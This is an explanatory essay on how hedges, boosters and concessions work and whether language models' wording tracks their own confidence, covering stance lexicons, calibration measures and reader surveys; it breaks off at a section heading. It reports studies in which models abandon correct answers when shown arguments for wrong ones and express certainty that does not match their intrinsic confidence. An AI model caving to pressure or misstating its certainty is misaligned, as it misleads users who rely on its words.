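# Reading a language model's certainty and candour from hedges, boosters and concessions

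## What are hedges, boosters and concessions, and what could they tell us about a model?

Hedges, boosters and concessive constructions show how firmly a writer commits to a claim. A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's stated commitment, as "perhaps" does in "Perhaps the shop has closed". A booster raises it, as "clearly" does in "The shop has clearly closed". A concessive construction grants one point and asserts another in spite of it, as in "Although the lights are on, the shop has closed". Linguists call any expression of certainty, uncertainty or source of knowledge an epistemic marker, such as a hedge, a booster or a word like "reportedly". They count these markers in large bodies of text using a stance lexicon, a list of the markers with rules for matching them.

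Applied linguists developed these categories by studying human writing, mainly academic prose. Researchers now apply them to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of human writing. Users normally have only a chatbot's words to go on when judging how sure it is, so the categories would help them if words such as "probably" and "clearly" reflected the model's certainty.

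Suppose a user asks when the bridge in a small town opened, and a model gives this (invented) answer:

> The Mill Lane bridge **probably** (hedge) opened in 1931. **Although** the town archive burned down (concession), newspaper reports **clearly** (booster) support that date.

Each device acts on a different claim. "Probably" makes the date less certain, while "clearly" strengthens the link between the reports and the date. A reader might wonder why clear support yields only a probable year. "Although" contrasts the fire with the newspapers. According to *Corpus-based Semantics of Concession* (2010), one part of a concessive construction creates an expectation and the other denies it. Here the burnt archive leads the reader to expect that no evidence survives, and the newspapers cancel that expectation. In argument, according to ICAR's *Concession*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation,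 a speaker who concedes grants the opponent's view some validity but keeps the original conclusion. That definition doesn't require the speaker to have become less sure, and the several types of concession differ on this point.

### Where the categories come from

The term "hedge" entered linguistics with Lakoff's (1973) *Hedges*, which started from experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider. Her subjects ranked robins closest to the ideal of a bird, followed by eagles, chickens and penguins, with bats near the bottom. Lakoff argued that if membership of a category comes in degrees, so does the truth of a sentence that asserts it. He formalised this with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. On his rough scale, a man of five feet nine is tall to degree 0.55 but very tall only to degree 0.2.

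Lakoff described hedges as words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". His central example is "sort of". "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or nearly so, whereas "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without qualification. His list also includes "very" and "really", which would look out of place on a modern list of hedges. Hedges in his sense had little to do with doubt, since someone who calls a chicken "sort of a bird" knows what a chicken is.

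Later linguists extended the term "hedge" from the content of a sentence to the speaker's relation to it. *Hedging*, a guide to the literature from Viadrina, a German university, traces part of this change to a study of doctors' talk by Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), which separated "approximators" from "shields". In "His feet were sort of blue", "sort of" is an approximator because it changes what the sentence claims about the feet. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield. It weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing the colour described, so it bears on confidence in a way that the approximator does not. The guide agrees with a critic, Skelton, who thought the distinction worked only in the abstract.

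Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, placed hedges and boosters in a wider scheme based on 240 research articles from eight disciplines and on interviews with researchers. In this scheme, stance covers how writers present themselves and convey their judgements, opinions and commitments, and it has four elements. Hedges ("possible", "might") withhold full commitment and present a claim as opinion. Boosters ("obviously", "demonstrate") express certainty and also signal solidarity with the audience. Attitude markers ("unfortunately", "remarkable") convey feeling about a claim, and self-mention is the writer's use of "I" or "we". Hedges were the most common of the four in the articles, at 14.5 per thousand words.

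Hyland studies the commitment that writers express, and he knew that this can differ from what they believe. One sociologist who wanted a strong, committed voice on the page told him that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say". A booster from that writer reflects a decision about self-presentation. The framework was therefore never meant to reveal a state of mind from a marker, even in people, and this matters when it is applied to machines. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) has since applied the same four categories to 145 argumentative essays generated by ChatGPT and compared them with 145 by British students.

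### What a hedge can be doing

"Probably" in the bridge answer may express doubt, but hedges have at least two other common uses. They can show that a figure is approximate. A writer who has the survey drawings can be entirely sure that "the bridge is about 40 metres long". Hedges can also spare the reader's feelings. Someone who writes "You might want to check the spelling of the engineer's name" has often already checked it and found it wrong.

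*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) gives a similar account of hedges in academic prose. Writers use them to state a claim as exactly as the evidence allows, to protect themselves if it later proves wrong, and to show respect for the readers who have to accept it. Hyland adds that these functions overlap so much that an analyst often cannot assign a given hedge a single motive. Jiang and Hyland likewise define hedges as arising from either uncertainty about the truth or concern about the effect on readers. Holmes (1990), as cited by Viadrina, found that women in conversation frequently used hedges to signal solidarity with the person they were talking to, rather than to express uncertainty.

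Language models learn from text in which people put the same few words to all of these uses, so the words are ambiguous when a model uses them too. The ambiguity is worst in performed hesitancy, which is wording that sounds uncertain but names no evidence, limit or alternative to support the uncertainty. In "It's hard to say for sure, but the bridge opened in 1931", for example, the opening clause gives the reader nothing to check.

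### Confidence, truth and candour

Even when a hedge clearly expresses doubt, it may not be clear what a reader can infer from it. The reader may want to know the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how sure the model is of the statement, or only how likely the claim is to be true. The reader may also be interested in the model's candour, which means saying what it takes to be true and volunteering the known weaknesses that the reader would want to know.

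The bridge example shows how these can differ. Suppose the bridge opened in 1934, and that before answering, the model searched the web and found two newspaper reports giving 1931 and an engineer's certificate giving 1934. A researcher then asks the same question another 20 times, with the same search results, and the model gives 1931 in 15 answers and 1934 in the other five.

"Probably" then suits the model's intrinsic confidence quite well, since the model sticks to its date three times in four. But the claim is false, and the answer lacks candour because it leaves out the certificate, which a local historian would most want to hear about. If the bridge had opened in 1931, the claim would have been true with the same wording and the same repeated answers. Adding a sentence about the certificate would have made the answer more candid without changing "probably". So a reader who correctly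 takes the hedge as a sign of confidence still can't tell from it whether the claim is true or whether the answer is candid.

### How researchers estimate intrinsic confidence

In this literature intrinsic confidence is the output of a procedure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out a version that later studies adapted. They extract the assertion from the model's answer, put the same question to the model again $k$ times, and have a second language model, the judge, check whether each new answer contradicts the assertion. Confidence in an assertion $A$ is one minus the share of new answers that contradict it:

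$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

The researchers used $k = 20$. For the bridge, 5 of the 20 new answers contradict "the bridge opened in 1931", so the estimate is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. An answer of "I think it was 1931" counts as agreement despite its hedge, because the aim is to measure confidence separately from the wording and then compare the two. The judge seems dependable on this narrow task. Across 100 randomly chosen examples, scores based on its verdicts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

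Details of the scoring can change the result. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ask the judge whether each new answer supports the assertion, and count an unclear case as half a contradiction. If 13 of 20 answers support a claim, 4 contradict it and 3 are unclear, the score is 1 − 5.5/20, or 0.725. Counting only the contradictions would give 0.80. They too draw 20 samples, because earlier work found that drawing more adds little and that 10 are generally enough in similar set-ups.

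Twenty is still a small sample for judging a single sentence. A plain count of contradictions changes the estimate in steps of 0.05 (0.025 with the half-point rule). If a model's true rate of agreement is 0.75, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.10, so a difference between 0.75 and 0.85 on one sentence means little. Averages over many sentences are much more reliable, and most findings in this area rely on them.

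A deeper limitation is that resampling measures only how stable a model's answers are. A model that has picked up a widespread error from its training text may repeat it 20 times out of 20 and score a perfect 1.0. The score also depends on the sampling settings, since a model run with no randomness gives the same answer every time and looks certain of everything. Researchers can estimate confidence in other ways, such as from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Liu and colleagues tried alternatives in preliminary experiments but left them out of their main ones because they matched poorly with how decisive the wording was. That reason is slightly awkward, because choosing a measure for its fit with the wording tends to make the wording look like a better guide to confidence than it is.

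### Factual and faithful calibration

Once researchers have a number for a model's intrinsic confidence, they can check whether its wording matches that number, which is separate from whether the wording matches the facts. Factual calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and how often the statements are true. If readers take "probably" to mean about a 75% chance, a factually calibrated model is right in about 75 of every 100 sentences that use the word. Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the statements are true.

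A model's markers can match its own certainty without matching its accuracy, or the reverse. If a model attaches "certainly" to a mistake it repeats in every sample, the marker is faithful but factually wrong. Another model might hedge every answer about medieval history because it was trained to, and because it often gets such questions wrong, yet give the same answer each time somebody asks. Its hedges would then reflect how often it is wrong, but not how certain it is. *MetaFaith* and the work of Yona and colleagues concern faithfulness, whereas *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) relates a model's markers to its accuracy.

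Yona and colleagues turn faithfulness into a score by way of decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would give to an assertion judging only by the response. For a response with $n$ assertions,

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A} \left|\,\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\,\right|$$

where $\text{dec}(A)$ is the decisiveness of assertion $A$. Suppose readers take "probably" as 0.70. Then the claim about the bridge's date, with intrinsic confidence of 0.75, scores 0.95. A flat "the bridge opened in 1931", with decisiveness of 1, would score 0.75. The formula takes the absolute gap, so it penalises needless hedging as much as missing hedging, and the actual opening date appears nowhere in it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use the term "faithfulness gap" for the failure in which a model's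 answers vary from one query to the next and its wording does not reflect the variation.

Someone who only needs the date of the bridge should care about factual calibration, and anyone who treats the words as evidence about the model should care about faithful calibration.

### What a reliable reading would require

The faithfulness score relies on human readers' interpretation of "probably", but a model might use the word differently. Liu and Cohan (2026) consider this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* If a model always attached "perhaps" to statements it was very sure of, contrary to human usage, readers who learned this pattern could still use the word to judge the model's confidence.

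To test for such a code they define marker internal confidence: the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker on a given task. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences of a history quiz, with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the marker internal confidence of "probably" on that quiz is 0.75. (A real estimate needs more data, and they drop markers that appear fewer than ten times.)

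For readers to interpret a model's markers, the same word should mean the same confidence across texts. If "probably" averages 0.75 on history questions and 0.95 on arithmetic, a reader can't tell which value applies in an answer about tax law. Different words should also mean different confidence. If "possibly" averages 0.81 and "almost certainly" averages 0.83, the two phrases in effect mean the same thing. Liu and Cohan check stability by measuring how much each marker's average varies across datasets, and distinctness by measuring how far apart different markers' averages are within a dataset.

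Both properties have to hold. A model that used every marker at an average confidence of 0.8, on every task, would be perfectly stable, but its choice of marker would carry no information. A weaker property would also be useful. If the markers only kept their order from task to task, with "almost certainly" always above "possibly", a reader could tell which kind of claim the model was generally surer of, but not how sure it was of either.

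## How is a list of stance words built, and what does it miss?

The builder of a stance lexicon chooses words such as "probably", labels each one a hedge or a booster, writes rules for finding them in running text, and discards matches that don't express stance. A careful builder also checks these judgements with a second person and considers whether strong markers should count for more than weak ones. Papers tend to describe these steps in an appendix, but the choices can greatly affect the results. Two lists published in 2026 can be used to score the same short passage and have no matched hedges in common.

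### Reading every line

Applied linguists use the most painstaking method, which is to check every match by hand. Hyland found 140 different stance markers in the research articles he studied. Jiang and Hyland searched a set of essays for the same items with a concordancer, a program that prints every occurrence of a word together with the text around it. They then read each line and kept it only if the word was expressing stance. They would count "may" in "The bridge may be unsafe", but not in "Pedestrians may use the bridge after six", where it gives permission. They also dropped every "we" that included the reader, because that isn't self-mention.

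As a check, both of them coded the same 10% sample independently, and they agreed on 96% of it. Raw agreement can flatter coders when most lines fall into one class. Suppose 90% of the lines are genuine stance uses and two careless coders each accept nine lines in ten at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

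Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 96% observed and 82% expected, kappa is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78. That is still good agreement, but further from perfect than 96% suggests.

Reading the lines removes wrong senses, but the researcher still has to decide what a category should contain. "Must" supplies 83 of the 222 boosters in the ChatGPT essays. It can express a confident inference ("the bridge must have opened by 1932") or an obligation ("the council must repair the bridge"), and argumentative essays often state obligations. Only the inferences are relevant to how certain the writer is. A single word can also make up a large share of a total. "Would" accounts for 599 of the 1,659 hedges in the student essays, so leaving it off the list would reduce the count by more than a third.

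The method also doesn't scale. Jiang and Hyland ended up with 3,824 markers, which two people can manage. Studies of language models often involve millions of words of output, so researchers have to rely on matching rules and spot checks.

### Is "I think" a hedge or a booster?

Even specialists' lists disagree about common words. Jiang and Hyland, following Hyland, count "think" and "believe" as boosters. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) put "I think" and "I believe" among the expressions that weaken a claim, using the older label "plausibility shield" from the work on doctors' talk.

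Each choice suits its material. A student who writes "I believe boxing should be banned" is taking a side, and the verb adds conviction, while someone who says "I think the bridge opened in 1931" is leaving room to be wrong. The verb's effect depends on whether the claim is an opinion or a matter of fact, which a word list can't detect. When a chatbot answers factual questions, these verbs are usually better read as expressing doubt.

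"Think" and "believe" make up 142 of the 771 boosters in the student essays. Counting them as hedges instead would raise the ratio from 2.2 hedges per booster to 2.9. Oddly, the list classes "feel" and "in my opinion" as hedges, so "I feel the bridge is ugly" counts as lowering the writer's commitment, while "I think the bridge is ugly" counts as raising it. "Certain" is listed as both a hedge and a booster, presumably because "to a certain extent" weakens a claim and "it is certain" strengthens one.

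Zhou and colleagues divide epistemic markers more finely than a two-column list allows. Their weakeners include plausibility shields and approximators such as "about". Their strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs, which take the truth of a claim for granted. "The engineer realises the bridge is unsafe" presupposes that the bridge is unsafe, but "believes" in place of "realises" would not. A further type, the evidential marker, indicates where the information came from. "According to the town records" tends to support a claim, while "I heard" tends to weaken it.

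They collected their expressions from earlier linguistic work, their own brainstorming and 45 examples from paid crowd workers, then chose 50 templates. To see whether the types mattered, they added each template to trivia questions ("What is the capital of France? I think it's...") and let a model finish the sentence. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners. Factive verbs accounted for much of the difference. On capital cities, accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's..." and 100% with many other templates.

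A list that put "we realize" and "undoubtedly" in one booster column would have hidden that. In a popular training dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that expressions of uncertainty were more common in answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in questions. The models may therefore have been imitating the text in which each phrase normally appears, and the effect probably has little to do with confidence. The researchers supplied the markers in this experiment, so the results don't show what "I think" means when a model chooses the phrase itself.

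### A short list with strict rules

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, needed a lexicon for about 15 million words. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each post, then judged eleven altered versions of it. Some versions changed a trivial detail, some added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and some retold the story in neutral first-person or third-person prose. Each verdict came with a one-paragraph explanation, which the researchers scored for stance:

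$$\text{net stance} = \frac{\text{boosters} - \text{hedges}}{\text{words}} \times 100$$

The lexicon has only 19 entries. The twelve hedges are "seem" and "appear" with their endings, "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". The seven boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The program matches whole words, so the "may" inside "maybe" doesn't count a second time. It ignores a hedge or booster if "not", "never" or another negation occurs in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

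Much of the work of building the list was deciding which words to exclude. The researchers left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which look like cautious words and each occurred tens of thousands of times in the explanations. They read 200 random examples and found no hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest attributed reasonableness to a feeling. The researchers also excluded "would" and "should", which mostly described hypothetical cases or duties, and "however", "although" and "while", which they regarded as organising the text.

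The design is sensible, but the rules still make mistakes, as these invented examples show. In "She did not answer, perhaps because she was tired", "not" falls within three words of "perhaps", so the program discards a real hedge. In "This is not, to my mind, clearly wrong", "not" is one word too far from "clearly" to rule it out, so the program counts "clearly" as a booster. The rule for "appear" accepts any ending, so the program counts a hedge in "He insulted the bride's appearance". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that the list only partly captures phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", and that their exclusions may not suit other subjects.

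Their main stance finding was that retelling a story made the explanations more assertive. Net stance rose by 0.048 for the first-person versions and 0.082 for the third-person ones. They concluded that how a user presents a dilemma affects how authoritatively a model gives advice. The change is small, however, since in 100-word explanations a rise of 0.082 means one extra booster, or one fewer hedge, in roughly every twelve explanations. Trivial edits to the posts moved the score by up to 0.025, so some of the smaller effects, such as a 0.013 shift towards confidence, could easily be noise.

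The instructions also changed. The models were told to "evaluate" the original posts, but to give "a clear judgment" on the retold versions. A model that follows the second instruction might well use fewer hedges, whoever narrates the story.

### A long list with loose rules

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, made nearly the opposite choices. They studied whether a model sticks to a correct answer. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and whenever a model was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. The researchers then looked for wording that was associated with keeping or abandoning an answer.

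The hedge list has 25 entries. Most linguists would recognise ten of them as hedges, including "perhaps", "might" and "unclear". The other fifteen are words of contrast or concession, such as "but", "although", "though", "yet", "granted" and "admittedly", which need not signal doubt about the conclusion. The list omits "probably" and "likely". The confidence list contains "clearly" and "certainly", but also "therefore", "thus" and "hence", which mark a step in an argument and can just as well introduce a tentative conclusion.

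The program looks for each entry as a run of letters anywhere in the text, ignoring capitals, and has no rule for negation. If it counts every match of every entry, "thought" counts as the hedge "though", and "attribute", "contribute" and "distribution" each count as the hedge "but". "Although" counts twice, as itself and as "though", and "enthusiasm" counts as the confidence word "thus". In a history answer, "this right" counts as the confidence phrase "is right", because "this" ends in "is".

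The three lists treat ordinary words in strikingly different ways:

| Word | Jiang and Hyland | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Nikeghbal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | booster | booster | confidence word |
| probably | hedge | hedge | not listed |
| would | hedge | deliberately excluded | not listed |
| although | not listed | deliberately excluded | hedge |
| admittedly | attitude marker | not listed | hedge |
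| think | booster | not listed | not listed |
| therefore | not listed | not listed | confidence word |

Nikeghbal and colleagues used their list to count hedges in models' initial answers, before any challenge, and found more in the answers that the models later abandoned. They took this as a sign that models which expressed more uncertainty at the start were more likely to change their answers, but stressed that their word counts were descriptive and didn't establish a cause.

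The association may well be real, but the label "uncertainty" is doubtful. Because the list includes so many contrast words, a high score could mean only that the model compared the options ("B is tempting, but..."). An answer that discusses a rival option might be easier to overturn even if the model never expressed doubt. Subject matter could also produce the pattern. Models gave up 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes and only 20.9% on elementary mathematics, and answers about ethics probably contain more uses of "but" and "while" than calculations do. A recount using only the ten conventional hedges, matched as whole words and compared within each subject, would help separate these explanations. The researchers have released their records, so someone could do this.

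The same study also counted phrases of resistance ("I maintain") and capitulation ("I was wrong") in the replies to the challenge. Replies that gave way contained about six times as many capitulation phrases as those that held firm. That result is easier to accept but also less informative, because someone who writes "I was wrong" has nearly always changed their answer.

### One passage, two scores

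The following invented passage has exactly 40 words:

> The council granted funds for the bridge in 1930, although work began a year later. Local historians attribute the design to Ada Crane, but one newspaper thought her brother drew it. The brother probably helped. The design is clearly hers.

The text contains one hedge ("probably") and one booster ("clearly") under van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rules. That gives 2.5 hedges per 100 words and a net stance of zero.

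With the *Who Flips?* list, the program counts six hedges: "granted", "although", the "though" inside "although", the "but" inside "attribute", the word "but" itself and the "though" inside "thought". The one confidence word is again "clearly". The hedge rate is now 15 per 100 words, six times the earlier rate, and the same net-stance formula would give −12.5. The program also misses "probably", the only word in the passage that most readers would call a hedge.

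Matching whole words would cut the six hedges to three: "granted", "although" and "but". Someone reading the lines would then remove "granted", since it refers to the council giving money. More careful matching won't remove "although" and "but", because whoever built the list chose to count them as hedges.

A hand-checker using Hyland's items would have to consider "thought" as a possible booster, but would probably reject it because it reports the newspaper's opinion rather than the writer's. The matching rules in the two 2026 studies don't make that distinction. All three lists would also miss doubt expressed without a marker. They would give a score of zero to "The only source for the date is a letter written forty years later", although that sentence should make a careful reader much less sure of the date.

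### Programs that learn to find hedges

Computer scientists have long tried to improve on fixed lists by training programs on examples. *BioScope*, a 2008 collection of biomedical texts, was important because its annotators marked both the uncertain words and their scope, the text the uncertainty applies to. In "The certificate, which may be a forgery, gives 1934", "may" applies only to the claim about forgery. In a plain count, it would apply to the whole sentence.

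BioScope then supplied part of the data for the 2010 CoNLL shared task, a competition in hedge detection. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) explains that the organisers wanted to separate factual from uncertain statements so that programs could extract information more safely. For example, someone building a database of genes would not want to store "this gene may cause the disease" as a fact. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (2017) says the task had a lasting influence and describes the methods researchers have tried, from hand-written patterns to classifiers trained on labelled text.

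The rest of the competition data came from Wikipedia, where editors had marked "weasel words", phrases that seem specific but leave the claim vague. For example, "It has been claimed that..." doesn't identify who made the claim. Such phrases are poorly sourced, but they don't necessarily express doubt. *You should probably read this* (2024), which achieved a new top score on the Wikipedia data by combining words with their parts of speech, gives "clearly" as an example of a weasel word. The paper therefore treats "clearly" as a hedge, although it is the only word in the table above that all three lists class as expressing confidence. A detector learns its annotators' definition of "hedge", so anyone who uses a ready-made detector is also using that definition.

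*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) applied two such tools to explanations written by language models. One scores each sentence for certainty and was trained on human ratings of statements from news and scientific articles. The other labels individual words with categories from the 2010 task: epistemic cues ("the blocks may fall"), doxastic cues (which concern what somebody believes) and conditional cues (which make one claim depend on another). The sentence score can take account of wording that no list contains. But a tool trained on scientific findings may misjudge a chatbot's everyday explanations, and readers can't see the reasons for its scores as they can with a list.

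### Asking a language model to do the reading

A newer option is to describe the feature in a prompt and have a language model label the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this alongside their word counts when they examined reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each trace contained verification, where the model that wrote it tested its own judgement, for example by building the best case for the person it was about to blame. They told Gemini not to count "maybe" or "possibly" without some analysis of an alternative.

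The two methods gave opposite impressions of QwQ-32B. It hedged more than the other models, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words, which made it look the most deliberative. But the labels showed strong verification in only 14% of its traces, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was also the most likely to commit to a verdict before weighing both sides. Its traces repeatedly returned to earlier points with phrases such as "but wait", and little changed as a result.

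On a sample of 99 traces, the labels agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a kappa of 0.65 for whether verification was present and 0.58 for whether it was strong or weak. This makes them useful but far from exact. They are also sensitive to how the researcher sets up the task. The paper's main text reports verification in 45.8% of traces, while an appendix reports it in 85.6%, so any single percentage is hard to rely on.

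Word lists have a similar weakness, because the result can depend on how the researcher divides the text. In the same traces, van Nuenen and Sachdeva located the first phrase that took a side. When they defined "early" as the first 15% of the whole trace, 8.9% of traces committed early. When they searched for the same phrases but skipped the opening summary of the story and defined "early" as the first third of what remained, the figure was 58.2%.

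The clear advantage of a list over a model is that anybody can see why it produced a particular score. The faults in the "though" and "but" rules are easy to find because the researchers published the rules. Comparable errors in a language model would be harder to catch.

### How strong is each word?

If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" are both on the list, a simple count treats them as equal hedges. To weight them differently, researchers need to know how much confidence each expression conveys, so they usually ask people to assign each one a number.

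Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". The participants estimated, in steps of five from 0 to 100, how probable the speaker thought the event was. Each participant saw 14 uncertainty expressions twice. The researchers chose statements that were impossible to check, such as that someone's boss has two pets, so that people would respond to the expression rather than draw on their own knowledge.

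Individuals varied, but the group ranked the expressions consistently, and the most common answer rose steadily as the wording became more confident. Belem and colleagues scored language models against the full spread of answers. If 30% of people give 70 for "probable", a model that answers 70 scores 0.30, which is the chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person. Seven of the ten models they tested gave broadly human-like numbers.

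When a factual statement could be checked, the models' ratings of the speaker's confidence depended heavily on whether it was true, far more than people's ratings did. In the researchers' example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, in each of which scientists believed a claim was "probable". For the passage about human activity causing climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude" this. For the one linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". A model that behaves this way is a poor instrument for measuring hedges, because it may rate a sentence as more confident when it also rates the claim as true.

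In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions without any surrounding sentence, ten times each, and compared the results with a benchmark that pools 20 surveys of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, they tended to give higher numbers than people did.

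"Possible" was the most troublesome word. Its average was about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But people split into a group who put it near zero and a group who put it near fifty, so a weight of 0.37 would match few readers' sense of the word.

Opposite words don't have symmetrical values, either. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, rather than the 100 expected of exact opposites. A lexicon that subtracts the human value for "likely" from 100 to get "unlikely" will therefore make the negative word too strong or too weak for one audience or another.

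Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

### Giving a hedge a spread

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a lexicon that tries to record disagreement between readers as well as the average. Each expression gets a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 showing how common each interpretation is. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fix its shape:

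$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \alpha + \beta$$

The mean is the typical reading, and the concentration describes how closely readers agree. Suppose two expressions both have a mean of 0.7, one with $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$ and the other with $\alpha = 70$ and $\beta = 30$. The standard deviation is about 0.14 for the first, so readings of 0.55 or 0.85 are common. It is about 0.05 for the second, so nearly all readings are close to 0.7. In a lexicon with one number per word, the two expressions would be interchangeable.

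A Beta distribution can have a single hump or pile up at both ends, but it can't have one cluster near zero and another near one half. The values people give for "possible" cluster in those two places, so a Beta distribution would blur the two groups together.

The numbers in this lexicon also come from language models, not directly from people. One model proposed the expressions, from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt", and another wrote 20 sentences for each, using unverifiable statements such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then each rated every sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per expression. Part of the spread in scores therefore comes from differences between the three models and randomness within each, whereas in the theory it should come from differences between human readers.

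Yeh and colleagues checked the raters against people's scores from an existing benchmark and found a high rank correlation of 0.85. However, the raters' prompt included examples of human scores from the same earlier research, which probably made the test easier.

Yeh and colleagues use the lexicon to match an answer's wording to its chance of being correct. They estimate that chance, look up the expressions whose curves best match it, and have a model rewrite the answer with them. Across five models and three sets of questions, the method reduced the mismatch between wording and correctness by up to 58%. They also report gains of up to 66% in what they call faithfulness. This measure captures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, and it penalises a wrong answer most when readers agree that it sounded sure, so it differs from faithful calibration. The three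 models that rated the lexicon also scored the rewritten answers, so the improvement was measured only for those readers and might be smaller for people.

All of these weights describe how readers interpret a word, not how models use it. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimates the probability each expression corresponds to when models use it. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "I think" corresponds to 0.71, "almost certain" to 0.68 and "very likely" to only 0.36. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" corresponds to nearly 1 and "highly likely" to nearly 0. Figures that extreme may rest on few examples, but if the ordering is even roughly right, weights from a survey of human readers would rank some of these models' statements in reverse order of certainty.

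## Do a model's hedges follow its own uncertainty?

A model's hedges follow its own uncertainty only loosely. A model is usually somewhat less confident in a sentence it hedges than in one it leaves plain. Its choice of hedge is a much less reliable sign of its confidence, because models use different hedges at similar levels of confidence, and the same hedge at different levels in different tasks. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions, often with an instruction to hedge, so it may not apply to ordinary prose.

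### Plain answers to doubtful questions

In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemini, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They drew questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' queries. When the researchers simply asked for a one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged any of its answers. But resampling showed considerable uncertainty. On PopQA, even the most confident model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8.

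The researchers then asked the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain. To compare the results, they sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence, averaged the faithfulness scores within each band, and averaged the ten results. A simple average over all answers would make a model that never hedges look faithful whenever the questions are easy, because its score would equal its average confidence. On the banded measure such a model scores 0.5, since plain wording suits the highest band almost perfectly and the lowest hardly at all.

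Without the instruction to hedge, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With it, GPT-4 scored 0.63 and Gemini Ultra 0.70 on PopQA, and all other scores were below 0.60.

Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model wrote "probably" in every answer, whatever its confidence, and readers took the word to mean 0.70. If its confidence $v$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its score would be

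$$1 - \int_0^1 |0.7 - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}{2} = 0.71$$

Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, but that baseline only fits a model that is always decisive. A model that used the same hedge in every answer, regardless of its confidence, would score much higher than 0.5 and beat the best result in the study.

A more telling test is whether a model's wording gets firmer as its confidence rises. Yona and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two in plots for two of their best combinations of model and prompt. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

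Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 16 models and 10 datasets. With no instruction to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages still reached only 0.50 to 0.62. They also compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets. For 14 of the 16 models, the rank correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated.

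They also found a weakness in the 2024 procedure for judging decisiveness. On 300 hedged answers that people had already rated, its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while their revised procedure reached 0.67. Small differences between the 2024 scores therefore mean little. The main finding still holds, because it doesn't take a subtle judge to see that an answer contains no hedges.

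### Judging a marker by how often it is right

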